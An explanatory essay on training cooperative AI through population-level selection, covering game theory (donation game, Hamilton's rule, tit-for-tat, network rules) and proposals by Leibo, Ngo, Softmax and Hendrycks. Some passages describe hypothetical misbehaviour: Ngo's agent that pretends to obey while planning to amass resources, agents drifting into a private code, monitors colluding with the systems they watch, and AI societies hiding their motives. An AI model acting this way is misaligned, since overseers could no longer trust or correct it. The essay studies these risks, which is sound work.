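# Cultural and Biological Evolution as a Model for Training Cooperative AI: What Population-Level Selection Can and Cannot Guarantee

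## What does it mean to select a population for cooperation?

Selecting a population for cooperation means letting many artificial intelligence (AI) systems interact and then copying the ones that score well, with the aim of producing systems that help one another and perhaps help people. The method is modeled on evolution. Natural selection among genes, together with the selective copying of habits, skills and rules from one person to another, left humans able to cooperate with large numbers of non-relatives. Some AI researchers hope that a similar process, run on purpose, would do the same for machines. That hope calls for caution because selection destroys cooperation in the simplest model of helping that theorists use.

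### The donation game

In this literature, an agent cooperates when it gives something up so that another agent gains, and defects when it declines to do so. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by defecting, yet all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. The simplest example is the donation game, in which two agents each choose whether to help the other. Helping reduces the giver's payoff by c and raises the partner's by a larger amount b. If b is 3 and c is 1, two cooperators earn 3 − 1 = 2 each, and two defectors earn nothing. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator earns −1 and the defector earns 3. An agent therefore earns 1 more by defecting, whatever its partner does.

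Now suppose that a large population plays this game in random pairs. No pair meets twice, and nobody knows anything about a partner's past. Some agents are unconditional cooperators (ALLC), which always help, and the rest are unconditional defectors (ALLD), which never help. If cooperators make up a share x of the population, any agent meets a cooperator with probability x. A cooperator's expected payoff is therefore 3x − 1, and a defector's is 3x. The population's average payoff is x(3x − 1) + (1 − x)3x = 2x.

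| Share of cooperators | A cooperator earns | A defector earns | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.97 | 2.97 | 1.98 |
| 0.90 | 1.70 | 2.70 | 1.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | −0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | −0.97 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Defectors earn exactly 1 more than cooperators in every row. If agents that earn more leave more copies, the share of defectors grows every generation until hardly any cooperators remain, and average earnings fall from 2 towards 0. A defector near the end earns 0.03, far less than a cooperator earned when cooperators were common. Cooperators still decline, because the number of copies an agent leaves depends on how its earnings compare with those of its own generation, not earlier ones.

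Selection can lower a population's mean fitness, where a variant's fitness is the expected number of copies it leaves. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) cites as a starting point R. A. Fisher's 1930 fundamental theorem of natural selection, under which mean fitness rises steadily in the absence of mutation. But the theorem requires each variant to have a fixed fitness, so it does not apply to the donation game, where an agent's fitness depends on who else is in the population. A designer who scores agents one by one in such a game and keeps the top scorers will breed defectors, and the total score will fall.

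### Three conditions and one equation

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) gives three conditions a process must meet to count as evolution. Individuals must differ (variation), those differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce (selection), and offspring must resemble their parents in the traits that matter for survival and reproduction (transmission). *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) describes this account as perhaps the most cited.

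Lewontin stressed how little this requires. Inheritance may run through genes or culture. Resources need not be scarce, since two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still evolve if one divides faster. The "individuals" may be molecules or whole populations. He described experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues in which an enzyme copied bare strands of RNA in a test tube, and the RNA evolved. With an inhibitor in the mixture, a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the ordinary strand every 4.1 minutes; without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute. The mutant was therefore fitter only when the experimenters added the inhibitor. In AI training, fitness similarly depends on the scoring rule the designer chooses.

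The standard mathematical form of the process is the replicator equation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) traces to Taylor and Jonker in 1978. In its simplest version it reads

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that uses strategy i, fᵢ is the fitness of that strategy in the present mix, and f̄ is the average fitness of everybody. In words: a strategy spreads at a rate equal to its advantage over the average, and shrinks if it is below the average. For the cooperators above, the advantage is (3x − 1) − 2x = −(1 − x), so dx/dt = −x(1 − x). This is negative for every mix of the two types. With general costs and benefits the result is −c·x(1 − x), and b has dropped out. Making help ten times as valuable would not slow the decline at all, because random meetings hand the benefit to cooperators and defectors alike. (Repeated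 meetings, or a tendency of cooperators to meet each other, change the arithmetic.)

The replicator equation makes each strategy's growth proportional to its current share, so a strategy with share zero stays at zero. A population of only cooperators therefore stays cooperative forever, but any positive share of defectors, however small, ends that. This matters for training because observing a population with no defectors does not show how fragile its cooperation is.

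### Genes and culture

The replicator equation also describes imitation. Suppose each person compares their payoff from the last round with that of someone chosen at random. If the other person did better, the first adopts the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schlag showed in 1998 that this rule yields the equation. Theorists can therefore use the same mathematics for genetic evolution and for cultural evolution, which is change in a population's behaviour through imitation, teaching and selective copying.

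Genes and culture are passed on differently, though. Human genes pass from parents to children and are copied very accurately. People can also learn a skill, a belief or a norm (a shared rule of behaviour enforced by disapproval or punishment) from teachers, friends, books or the internet, and they often transform and reconstruct it, as the Cultural Evolution Society's *What is cultural evolution* notes. *Pursuing Darwin's curious parallel* (Mesoudi, 2017) adds that cultural traits can blend, whereas genes are discrete units. Culture also changes faster when people copy their peers than when they copy only their parents.

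Cultural and biological evolution also differ in how new variants arise. Genetic mutation is blind, meaning that it occurs without regard to what would be useful, whereas people often invent with a goal in mind. *Blind and Incremental or Directed and Disruptive* (2021) argues that cultural variation is directed in various ways, but that culture can still evolve in Darwin's sense. It rejects both the view of some scholars that directed variation rules out Darwinian evolution and the view of others that cultural variation is blind too. On its account, anyone who applies Darwinian theory to culture has to find out where the direction comes from.

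People are also selective about whom they copy, and may conform to the majority or follow those with prestige. A habit's fitness, meaning the number of copies it leaves, may then not match how much it benefits the people who have it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of enormous mansions. If people copy the prestigious, displays of prestige can grow more and more elaborate, much like peacocks' tails. This kind of copying might help or hinder a cooperative habit, depending on whom people admire.

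### What selection looks like in AI

The most literal way to transfer selection to AI is to copy the neural network itself. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at DeepMind trained a population of networks side by side. Each network first learns on its own by gradient descent, which makes small changes to its weights in the direction that improves its training score. The algorithm then measures each network's performance and replaces the weights of a network that lags behind with those of a better one. It also copies the better network's hyperparameters (settings of the learning process, such as the size of each step) and perturbs them at random. Learning resumes, and the cycle repeats.

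The researchers wanted better results in video games, translation and image generation, and did not study cooperation. But their method allows the measure that decides which network copies which to differ from the one that gradient descent improves, though the two ought to be correlated. A designer could in principle let each network learn to raise its own reward while selecting networks on something else, such as how well their partners do.

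Selection can also act on text instead of a model's weights. A language model, a network that produces text, behaves differently under different system prompts, the standing instructions that its operator writes. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of twenty agents that all ran on the same model and differed only in their prompts. The agents solved arithmetic problems for pay over 25 rounds. The experimenters replaced bankrupt agents with new ones, each given a rewritten version of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The design thus included variation, selection and transmission. When wrong answers cost money, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. When longer output cost money instead, the agents wrote less, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent. No rule penalised accuracy, but it depended on output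 length, so selection for shorter output reduced it too.

The same experiment included a control that studies of cooperation also need. In ten further runs, Pilgrim and colleagues removed and copied agents at random, regardless of success. Accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 per cent. With so few runs the change was not statistically significant, but the researchers could not rule out a mutation bias, a tendency of the copying step to push variants in one direction without selection. A language model rewrote the agents' instructions during copying, and it may have tended to make them longer and more careful. If a population of language-model agents grows kinder over the generations, researchers have to check whether selection favoured kindness or the model that rewrote the prompts kept adding it.

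Strategies for social dilemmas can spread between language-model agents in the same way, as advice or instructions, and nobody has to plan the selection. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models users who tell each other which AI model they use, what attitude they asked it to take and how satisfied they are. Users tend to copy those with better results, but they do not see the strategy the assistant follows, so they spread it unknowingly. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) also lets human responses determine how AI lineages reproduce. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* expects that humans will, at least at first, decide which systems receive computing resources and hence which lineages grow. These forms of selection give humans real control, but they do not ensure cooperation. As in the donation game, a user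 may well be satisfied with an assistant that drives hard bargains at other people's expense.

All these forms of selection work by multiplying copies, whereas gradient descent within one agent changes a single set of weights step by step. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares gradient descent to the development of one organism, and the choices of developers, consumers and regulators to the forces that determine which organisms survive and replicate. The population of arithmetic agents changed even though no agent learned anything. The agents had no memory and received no feedback, and nobody told them the payment rule.

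Population-based training combines selection with learning, and a copied network inherits what its source has learned. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired improvements Lamarckian. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) uses a mathematical model to compare it with blind Darwinian selection and with a scheme in which agents also generate and choose their own variants. When learning is effective enough, Lamarckian inheritance adapts faster than blind selection, and the agent-directed scheme is faster still. The paper warns that the faster systems also arrive sooner at whatever behaviour a mistaken criterion favours. Better learning therefore doesn't correct a score that favours defectors.

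### Four things a guarantee could mean

The claim that selection guarantees cooperation in a population of AI agents could mean at least four things, and evidence for one may give no support to another.

1. Cooperation can arise. Starting from a population with few cooperators or none, the process at least sometimes reaches one in which they are common. This needs a source of new variants, since copying alone cannot bring in a strategy that nobody has. A single successful run is enough to establish it, and it carries no promise about what happens afterwards.

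2. Cooperation resists rare invaders. The usual test is whether the strategy is evolutionarily stable, meaning that once it is common, no rare alternative can displace it. Write E(A, B) for what A earns against B. A strategy S is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative M, either E(S, S) > E(M, S), or the two are equal and E(S, M) > E(M, M). In the one-shot donation game ALLC fails, because it earns 2 against itself and a defector earns 3 against it. ALLD passes, with 0 against −1. The second half of the definition deals with ties. If S and M earn the same in every pairing, selection cannot hold M down, and the shares of the two wander at random, which biologists call neutral drift. Even a strategy that passes is safe only against small numbers of one kind of invader at a time.

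3. Cooperation prevails most of the time under constant mutation. If new variants keep appearing, a population need not settle on one strategy for good. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* describes its simulated users as fluctuating around an attractor, a region of behaviour to which the population keeps returning. The thing to measure is then the long-run average level of cooperation. Take the donation game once more and let agents also switch type at random, at a rate of one in a hundred per unit of time in each direction. The replicator equation with this addition settles at about 1 per cent cooperators. They never die out, and they never amount to anything.

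4. Cooperation persists with partners and situations that the agents never met in training. Fitness is always fitness in a particular population, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that a strategy's success may reflect peculiarities of the current mix and no lasting merit. An agent from a population of pure cooperators has perhaps never met a defector, in which case its score holds no information about how it would treat one. For agents that trained only with each other, human beings are also new partners. A training population can stay cooperative for as long as anyone cares to run it without settling this question.

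## Who proposes this for AI, and what do they expect from it?

The first researchers to argue at length for training AI among other agents aimed to produce intelligence. They treated cooperation as one of the problems that intelligent agents would have to solve. Later writers applied the idea to safety, and they disagree about whether the resulting agents should obey people or share goals with them.

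### Agents that set one another problems

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) begins with a solitary version of the board game Go. One player puts black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge with stones, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. With an opponent playing white stones, the game can occupy millions of people for millennia. The four researchers, all at DeepMind, thought AI research had the same problem as the solitary game, because engineers had to build each training environment by hand and the supply of environments limited how clever an agent could become.

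Their remedy was to let the agents create problems for one another. When one agent changes its behaviour, the best response for the others changes. As the others learn it, the first agent's situation changes in turn. Leibo and colleagues call the resulting sequence of challenges an autocurriculum. They apply the term to evolution as well as to learning. For example, early photosynthesising organisms filled the air with oxygen, and later species had to adapt to it. One of the algorithms they describe is close to selection in the strict sense. It lets subpopulations grow in proportion to their success, so a successful strategy soon faces more crowding.

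An autocurriculum may not produce lasting progress. A population that plays something like rock-paper-scissors can cycle through the same three strategies forever, and a program that trains against itself may lose the ability to beat its own older versions. Leibo and colleagues suspect that humans escaped such cycles because their cultures preserve knowledge for so long.

Social dilemmas produce another kind of challenge. If everyone overfishes a lake, one person's restraint will not save the fish, so enough of the fishers must change together. An institution, which the paper defines as a system of rules, norms or beliefs, can bring this about by punishing those who take too much. In one simulation, some agents learned to do this policing themselves. But policing takes effort, and each agent would rather leave it to others. Agents that cooperate but do not help to punish are called second-order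 free riders, and a further institution to deal with them must also be maintained.

The paper calls this a "no-free-lunch" property of social dilemmas, meaning that when one is solved, another appears elsewhere. It argues that punishment may take little effort where breaches are easy to see, as with the use of farmland, but that this probably doesn't hold in general, and that relying on reputation gives cheats a reason to inflate theirs. It lists stating the property formally and testing it by experiment among the open questions. If the property holds, a population of agents will keep facing new cooperation problems, which is useful for anyone who wants an endless supply of hard problems but a drawback for anyone who wants a guarantee of cooperation.

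Leibo also co-authored *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026), which makes the argument about safety directly. The paper objects to training powerful systems as if the world were a fixed source of feedback. Once such a system is in use, the people and programs around it adjust to it, so the world it acts in becomes less like the one it learned from. The paper calls for tests in which the other parties adapt, for institutions as part of the design, and for systems that preserve human agency.

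### Ngo's case for obedience

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo took the 2019 paper as a forecast. In *Multi-agent safety* (2020), he considered it plausible that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad cognitive skills like a human's, would come out of large simulated worlds full of interacting agents. He predicted that the most interesting behaviour of such agents would be behaviour that their reward function doesn't directly reward. For example, if agents are rewarded only for gathering virtual food, competition with other agents may push them to work out the physics of their world, invent ways to communicate or form coalitions.

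The usual kind of oversight, in which a supervisor rates an agent's work, is awkward in such a simulation because simulated food matters to nobody and it is unclear what would count as good behaviour. Ngo therefore cared about the motives that agents would keep after leaving the simulation. He compared them to human drives, which evolution formed over a very long time and which a few years of schooling or work hardly change.

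Ngo's example is an agent that learned to amass resources because this helped it in nearly every situation it met. Its developers then briefly train it further as a chief executive, a job in which they do not want it to hoard resources. The agent might lose its old goal, or it might infer that pretending to obey is the best way to amass more later. Either way, it would look to the developers like a good chief executive. Ngo thought the second outcome more likely because it takes only one extra inference, whereas the first requires undoing a goal that a long training process repeatedly reinforced.

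He proposed training obedience early. Humans, or figures that stand for them, would give instructions inside the simulated world, with large rewards for following them and large penalties for refusing. Many instructions should conflict with what the agents already want, so that only following instructions predicts the reward. He wanted agents to obey the spirit of an instruction, not merely its wording. He also wanted the commands to come plainly from humans. He argued that people did not evolve to want to spread their genes as such because the idea was too abstract for their motivational systems to pick up.

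Commenters on *Multi-agent safety* raised two objections. The first was that an agent that already wants to survive and gather resources could learn to follow instructions only because doing so serves those ends, the same shortcut as in the chief executive example. Ngo agreed that this was a concern but hoped that timing would help, since obedience training might start 20 per cent of the way through the process, whereas training for a job comes at 99 per cent or later. The second objection was that agents could exploit each other's obedience. If a population obeys a voice from the sky, an agent can benefit by climbing a tree and shouting "bring food". Selection would then favour agents that distrust any instruction not in exactly the usual form. Such agents would be harder to fool, but they might also ignore a human who phrased a request in an unfamiliar way.

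### A planner and a worker

In a follow-up that September, Ngo turned from rewards to the structure of the training environment. He started from a model by Fletcher and Doebeli in which altruism evolves through assortment, the tendency of cooperators to meet other cooperators more often than they would by chance. He noted that humans achieve assortment by recognising kin, watching how others behave and gossiping about it, sending signals of goodwill that are hard to fake, and choosing whom to deal with. He suggested that evolution would have made humans considerably more altruistic if they could also have looked directly into one another's brains.

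Ngo offered this only to show that the structure of an environment matters. He did not expect such changes to be a robust path to safe AGI, and he thought it much easier to make each agent's reward depend on the rewards of others. Yet an agent that wants everyone to do well still has reason to acquire resources. Ngo wanted agents whose only goal is to carry out someone else's goals, and he favoured producing them through a division of labour.

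1. In each episode a planner receives detailed instructions, in ordinary language, for a task too complicated to do alone.
2. A worker earns the same reward as the planner but never sees the instructions. It gets only short commands and feedback from the planner.
3. The instructions and the planner's reward change partway through the episode, so a worker that stops listening does badly.
4. Each worker trains with many planners on a very wide range of tasks, so that it learns to work out what a planner wants, whoever the planner is.

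Training favours workers that listen to planners mainly because the tasks vary. Suppose planners want wood in 95 tasks out of 100. A worker that always collects wood succeeds 95 times, while one that listens succeeds 100 times, so training favours the one that listens. If planners wanted wood every time, both workers would score the same and training would favour neither. So for every unwanted goal that a worker might acquire, there must be some task in which pursuing that goal lowers its score. Ngo accepted this requirement and left it to whatever process generates the tasks. The shared reward also doesn't ensure that planner and worker keep using English. One reader pointed out that a private code would serve them just as well unless the designer selects against it.

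Ngo added three further levers, modelled on the pressures that made humans comparatively obedient:

- Specialisation: an agent that sees little of its surroundings gains by following one that sees more.
- Learning from others: where most knowledge passes through culture, it pays to listen, and designers could encourage this by giving agents a permanent record to read and write.
- Large-scale coordination: when a task needs many hands, acting alone achieves little, and other agents may learn to detect and punish disobedience.

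He called these ideas speculative and said it was not clear that the planner-and-worker scheme would work. He worried, among other things, that agents might learn to obey other artificial agents and not humans. As a default test, he proposed putting an AI into unfamiliar simulated worlds with AIs it had never met and seeing whether they cooperate.

### Softmax and organic alignment

Softmax, a research lab co-founded by Emmett Shear, wants AI to have goals. Its *Align to flourish* defines organic alignment as what happens when individuals who depend on one another take on a shared goal, the healthy development and flourishing of their group. In the lab's main example, the body, liver cells and muscle cells do very different things but at a deeper level share the goal of keeping the organism well, and the organism is a new individual whose goals are not simply the sum of theirs. Softmax sees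 packs of animals, families and nations as further cases of the same process.

Softmax plans to repeat the same progression in software. It runs simple game-like simulations in which agents learn through trial, error and reward (reinforcement learning). It first wants agents that can align with each other in small groups, and a mathematical theory of how they do it. Successful groups would then act as larger and more capable agents, and their collective behaviour would become the training ground for the next level. After enough rounds, the lab expects agents that can enter into organic alignment with humans. A commenter on *Alignment first intelligence later* feared that the agents might instead see humans as parasites on their greater whole.

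Softmax contrasts this approach with what it calls hierarchical alignment, in which someone gives orders or writes rules and the AI complies. It argues that such control fails when the person or the rules are wrong, which becomes more likely as the AI becomes more intelligent. The lab calls control a trap because it works best on weak systems, where it is least needed. By contrast, it expects organically aligned agents to get better at aligning themselves as they become more intelligent.

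The analogy with bodies also shows where the plan could fail. Leibo and colleagues discuss cancer as a breakdown of cooperation, in which cells return to growing at the body's expense. Shear accepts the point, and said in an exchange on Twitter that organic alignment fails like a cancer, whereas hierarchical alignment fails like a coup. Every agent has to keep aligning itself, and any step can go wrong. He conceded that cells must be good at staying aligned and that the body still needs an immune system for when they don't. His questioner replied that the plan then depends on defence keeping up with attack, and that the immune system gives false comfort if a rogue agent can do damage much more easily than the others can stop it.

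The immune system is a large concession. Most of a body's cells also descend from one fertilised egg and carry nearly the same genes, so a liver cell that helps the body also helps pass on copies of its own genes. Separately trained agents have no such tie unless a designer provides one. The fact that evolution builds from the bottom up also proves little, because evolution cannot design from the top down.

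*Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026), a later essay from the lab, is more explicit about exploitation. It discusses a poll in which everyone must press a red or blue button. If most people press blue, everyone lives; if most press red, only those who pressed red survive. Language models that answered quickly often chose blue. Models that reasoned at length more often chose red, since anyone who presses red survives. Agarwal cautions that small changes in wording change the answers, so the comparison is suggestive at most. He argues that habitual kindness can be exploitable, and that reasoning that treats everyone else's choice as fixed can lead to a worse world.

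As a remedy, Agarwal proposes "Reinforcement Learning from Social Evolution", which trains AI in worlds where bargaining, reputation, delegation and the repair of broken trust have real consequences. The aim is cooperation that is not naive and is sustained by reputation, audits and institutions. Agarwal acknowledges that social life also produced cancers, arms races, slavery and factory farming, and that a society of AI agents might learn to defect and hide its motives faster than humans did.

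By late 2026 Softmax had published a good deal of argument but little that could test it. Softmax's *Writing* lists eight pieces, from a March 2025 statement to two October 2026 essays on trust and on the field of AI alignment, and describes none of them as an experimental result. The most technical item in *Media*, the lab's list of talks and interviews, is a July 2025 overview of how it uses multi-agent reinforcement learning to "evolve cooperation". The lab had also opened its simulated worlds to the public. Softmax's *Train, eval, test, repeat* invites people to enter their coding agents in ranked game leagues, and still gives organic alignment as the mission behind everything the lab does. These leagues might one day yield evidence on how agents learn to cooperate, but the rankings alone measure only who wins.

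### Evolving the safeguards

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, two AI safety researchers, use the word evolution more loosely. In a series of posts on practical AI safety, they suggest seeking safety through evolution as well as intelligent design. They do not expect anyone to build a flawless system in one go, so they want developers to reduce errors step by step, with prototypes, experiments and fast feedback, and to count a move from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent safe as a real gain.

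They also want AI systems to hold each other in check. Any single measure of good behaviour tends to fail once a capable system optimises for it, so other systems must push back, much as governments stop firms from killing people for profit. Their examples include AI watchdogs, lie detectors and filters for power-seeking actions. This can work only if no single agent is vastly more capable than the rest and the monitoring systems don't collude with the systems they monitor. Hendrycks has since argued that unguided evolution is dangerous, because competition among developers will tend to select selfish AI. The two positions are compatible if somebody shapes the competition.

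### Obedience or shared goals

All these writers expect an agent's conduct to depend heavily on the others it interacts with in training, and none of them expects interaction alone to make agents kind. They differ over what should change and who should choose it. Ngo would train individual workers, and a designer would decide which tasks reward them. *Align to flourish* has groups form at ever larger scales, with each agent learning its role from the others. In Hendrycks and Woodside's proposal, mostly the safeguards improve over time, and developers make many of the improvements.

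*The Selfish Machine* compares designers who select obedient AI systems to breeders domesticating animals. Leibo and colleagues describe domestication without a breeder. They cite a theory that small human societies punished violent members, often with death, and that this made aggressive temperaments rarer over many generations. A breeder can select animals that are tame towards the breeder, but a society that domesticates itself selects for whatever its own members will tolerate, regardless of what outsiders want.

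The choice between obedience and shared goals also determines how much an agent learns about exploitation. Ngo's planner and worker receive the same reward, so neither can gain at the other's expense. Their game is therefore not a social dilemma, and it lacks the incentive that ruined the cooperators in the donation game. But the worker never meets a planner who would profit from misusing it, so it has no reason in training to learn to notice one. Softmax's agents are supposed to keep their own goals and recognise partners who do not share them. They would have to learn this among agents that sometimes gain by defecting, where selection can just as easily favour the defectors.

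## When does selection favour cooperators over defectors?

Defectors always do better than cooperators when individuals meet at random, so selection favours cooperators only if enough of their help goes to other cooperators. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) surveys five mechanisms that can bring this about and gives an inequality for each, where b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the fitness the helper gives up. The mechanisms are kin selection, direct reciprocity (helping a partner who can return the help later), indirect reciprocity (where the chance of knowing a partner's reputation must exceed c/b), network reciprocity, and group selection (where b/c must exceed 1 plus the ratio of group size to the number of groups).

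### The Price equation and Hamilton's rule

George Price published an equation in 1970 that splits any change in a population into a part due to selection and a part due to imperfect copying. Give each agent a score p, which is 1 if it cooperates and 0 if it defects, so that the average of p is x, the share of cooperators. Let f be the number of copies the agent leaves. With the letters changed to match these, the version in van Veelen (2025), *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, reads

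f̄ Δx = Cov(f, p) + E(f Δp)

On the left, Δx is the change in the share of cooperators from one generation to the next, and f̄ is the average number of copies per agent. The selection term, Cov(f, p), is positive if cooperators leave more copies than defectors and negative if they leave fewer. The last term is the average difference in p between an agent and its copies, weighted by how many copies the agent leaves. It is zero when copying is exact. A mutation bias, like the one Pilgrim and colleagues could not rule out, makes it positive or negative.

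Now take the donation game with exact copying, so that only the covariance remains. An agent's fitness is f = f₀ − cp + bq, where f₀ is a baseline and q is the partner's score. Substituting this gives

Cov(f, p) = −c Var(p) + b Cov(q, p) = (rb − c) Var(p), with r = Cov(q, p)/Var(p)

The variance Var(p) equals x(1 − x), which is positive whenever both types are present. Cooperators therefore increase exactly when

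rb > c

Biologists call this Hamilton's rule, after W. D. Hamilton, who published it in 1964. The quantity r measures assortment, which is a cooperator's chance of meeting a cooperator minus a defector's chance of meeting one. Under random matching r is zero, and cooperators again decline at the rate c·x(1 − x), as in the replicator equation.

In his supplement, Nowak explains r with a simple picture that he credits to the biologist Alan Grafen. Each agent has a fraction r of its interactions with its own type and the rest with agents drawn at random. With b = 3, c = 1 and a population that is half cooperators, the earnings are as follows.

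| r | A cooperator meets a cooperator | A cooperator earns | A defector meets a cooperator | A defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The gap between the two types is 3r − 1, whatever the share of cooperators. They do equally well at r = 1/3. Cooperators gain ground at any higher r, even when they are rare, and lose ground at any lower r, even when they are nearly the whole population. The benefit b had no influence under random matching, but here a larger b lowers the threshold. If help were worth 10 instead of 3, cooperators would gain ground at any r above 1/10.

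### Where assortment comes from

Kinship is the classic source of assortment. Full siblings have an r of 1/2 and cousins 1/8, and J. B. S. Haldane's remark that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins reflects these values. At b/c = 3, selection favours helping a sibling but not a cousin. A designer of AI training can produce the same effect through matching. At the same b/c, cooperation spreads if agents play more than a third of their games against copies of the same parent and the rest against random partners. The agents need no memory or judgement. Unconditional cooperators do well under strong assortment, so selection puts no pressure on agents to notice a defector.

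Partner choice also produces assortment if cooperators can recognise one another and turn others away. The designer then influences r only indirectly, by showing agents some of their partners' past conduct and letting them refuse or leave, and r depends on how well the agents use this. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, argues that an explanation of why a trait spread must include the cause of r, because that cause can affect whether the trait is stable. For example, if cooperators find each other by a visible marker, defectors that display the marker also receive help, and r falls as these defectors multiply. Agents cannot fake a marker to get matched with cooperators when the designer does the matching from records of descent.

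A third source is space. If offspring stay near their parents, neighbours tend to be relatives, and help given to a neighbour often reaches another cooperator. But relatives who live side by side also compete for the same places, which can cancel the gain. In *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, Wild and West (2026) analyse a population in which reduced mixing raises relatedness but hinders cooperation, because the extra competition falls on kin. Selection for cooperation therefore depends on who competes with whom, as well as who plays with whom. *Human cooperation* (2013), a review that Nowak co-wrote, includes both in its definition of a mechanism. In training, a designer can set the two separately, for instance by letting agents play mostly with relatives but compete to be copied against the entire population.

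### Repeated meetings

Direct reciprocity can support cooperation even when agents meet at random. Suppose two agents play a round of the donation game, and after each round they play another with probability w, so they play 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Some agents play tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. The rest always defect (ALLD).

Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and earn (b − c)/(1 − w) each. When tit-for-tat meets ALLD, it pays c in the first round and refuses from then on, so it ends with −c and the defector with b. In a population made up almost entirely of tit-for-tat players, a rare defector therefore earns b while the residents earn (b − c)/(1 − w). The residents do better if b − c > b(1 − w), which simplifies to

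w > c/b

With b = 3 and c = 1, the chance of another round must exceed one third, so games must last more than one and a half rounds on average.

This threshold is about resisting defectors and leaves open how tit-for-tat became common. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors loses 1 in every pairing while they earn nothing from each other, so it does worse than they do. As Nowak points out, ALLD is evolutionarily stable in this game however large w is. Tit-for-tat starts to grow only once its share of the population exceeds c(1 − w)/[w(b − c)]. For b = 3 and c = 1 this gives:

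| Chance of another round | Average number of rounds | Tit-for-tat grows if its share exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.6% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.5% |

With a little assortment, tit-for-tat can spread among defectors even when it is rare. At w = 0.9, two tit-for-tat players earn 20 each, so a rare tit-for-tat player that meets another with probability r expects 20r − (1 − r). This is positive when r exceeds 1/21, far below the 1/3 that unconditional cooperators need.

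For a designer, w is the length of the interaction. Long interactions favour reciprocators if agents can remember what a partner did and cannot predict when the interaction will end. An agent that knows which round is last gains by defecting in it.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod made tit-for-tat famous with two computer tournaments in which strategies played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. Tit-for-tat won, even though it cannot outscore its partner within a match, because it never defects more often than the partner does. Its total came from long stretches of mutual cooperation with willing partners. The result therefore depended on which other strategies entered. Tit-for-tat would have finished last if all the others had been unconditional defectors, and it also does worse when players make mistakes.

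Repetition changes which strategy scores best, but *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* suggests that it need not change how a given agent behaves. The 2026 paper compares language models with people who had played 100 rounds in an earlier experiment. People earned an average of 212 units with a fixed partner and 157 with shuffled partners. Qwen cooperated every time and earned 300 in both settings, while Llama earned 240 and 233. Phi did better with shuffled partners, earning 248 rather than 177. These models were not under selection, so the results do not test the threshold. They also do not show whether Qwen reciprocates, because its partners never defected.

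### Neighbours on a network

Suppose now that each agent plays only with its neighbours on a network, and that copies spread only from neighbour to neighbour. Unconditional cooperators can then form clusters in which they mostly help each other. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, found that selection favours them if

b/c > k

where k is the number of neighbours per agent. *Evolutionary games on graphs* (2006) notes the likeness to Hamilton's rule, with 1/k in the place of r. At b/c = 3, agents arranged in a ring, with two neighbours each, clear the bar. Agents on a square grid with four neighbours do not.

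The rule assumes a large population in which every agent has the same number of neighbours. It also assumes that selection is weak, meaning the game makes only a small difference to fitness, and that agents are replaced when a random individual dies and its neighbours then compete for the empty site in proportion to their fitness. The original calculation used an approximation, but *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs* (2011) proved the result for large networks of this kind.

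The order of replacement can decide whether selection favours cooperation. If the process first picks an agent to reproduce, in proportion to its fitness in the whole population, and then puts the copy in the place of a random neighbour, selection never favours cooperation, however large b is, because a helper strengthens neighbours whose copies may overwrite it. A designer who wants the network effect should therefore delete agents at random and refill each slot from the slots around it. Population-based training as Jaderberg and colleagues described it instead replaces lagging networks, and their new weights can come from anywhere in the population, which breaks up clusters. A scheme that discards the worst half of the agents every round is also far from weak selection, so the proof does not cover it.

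Networks in which some agents have many more neighbours than others can depart far from the rule. Nowak reported that in simulations it was an excellent approximation for several irregular networks. But *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (2016), which calculates the critical ratio for any network, found large exceptions. In a star, where one hub connects to many outer agents, the average number of neighbours is just under two, yet no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation. When the hub dies, the outer agents compete for its place. They all received the same help from the hub, their only neighbour, so those that cooperated are worse off by the cost of cooperating. If the hubs of many such stars are joined to each other, the critical ratio drops to about 3/2. A designer therefore cannot rely on counting neighbours, but can calculate the ratio for a particular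 network before training starts.

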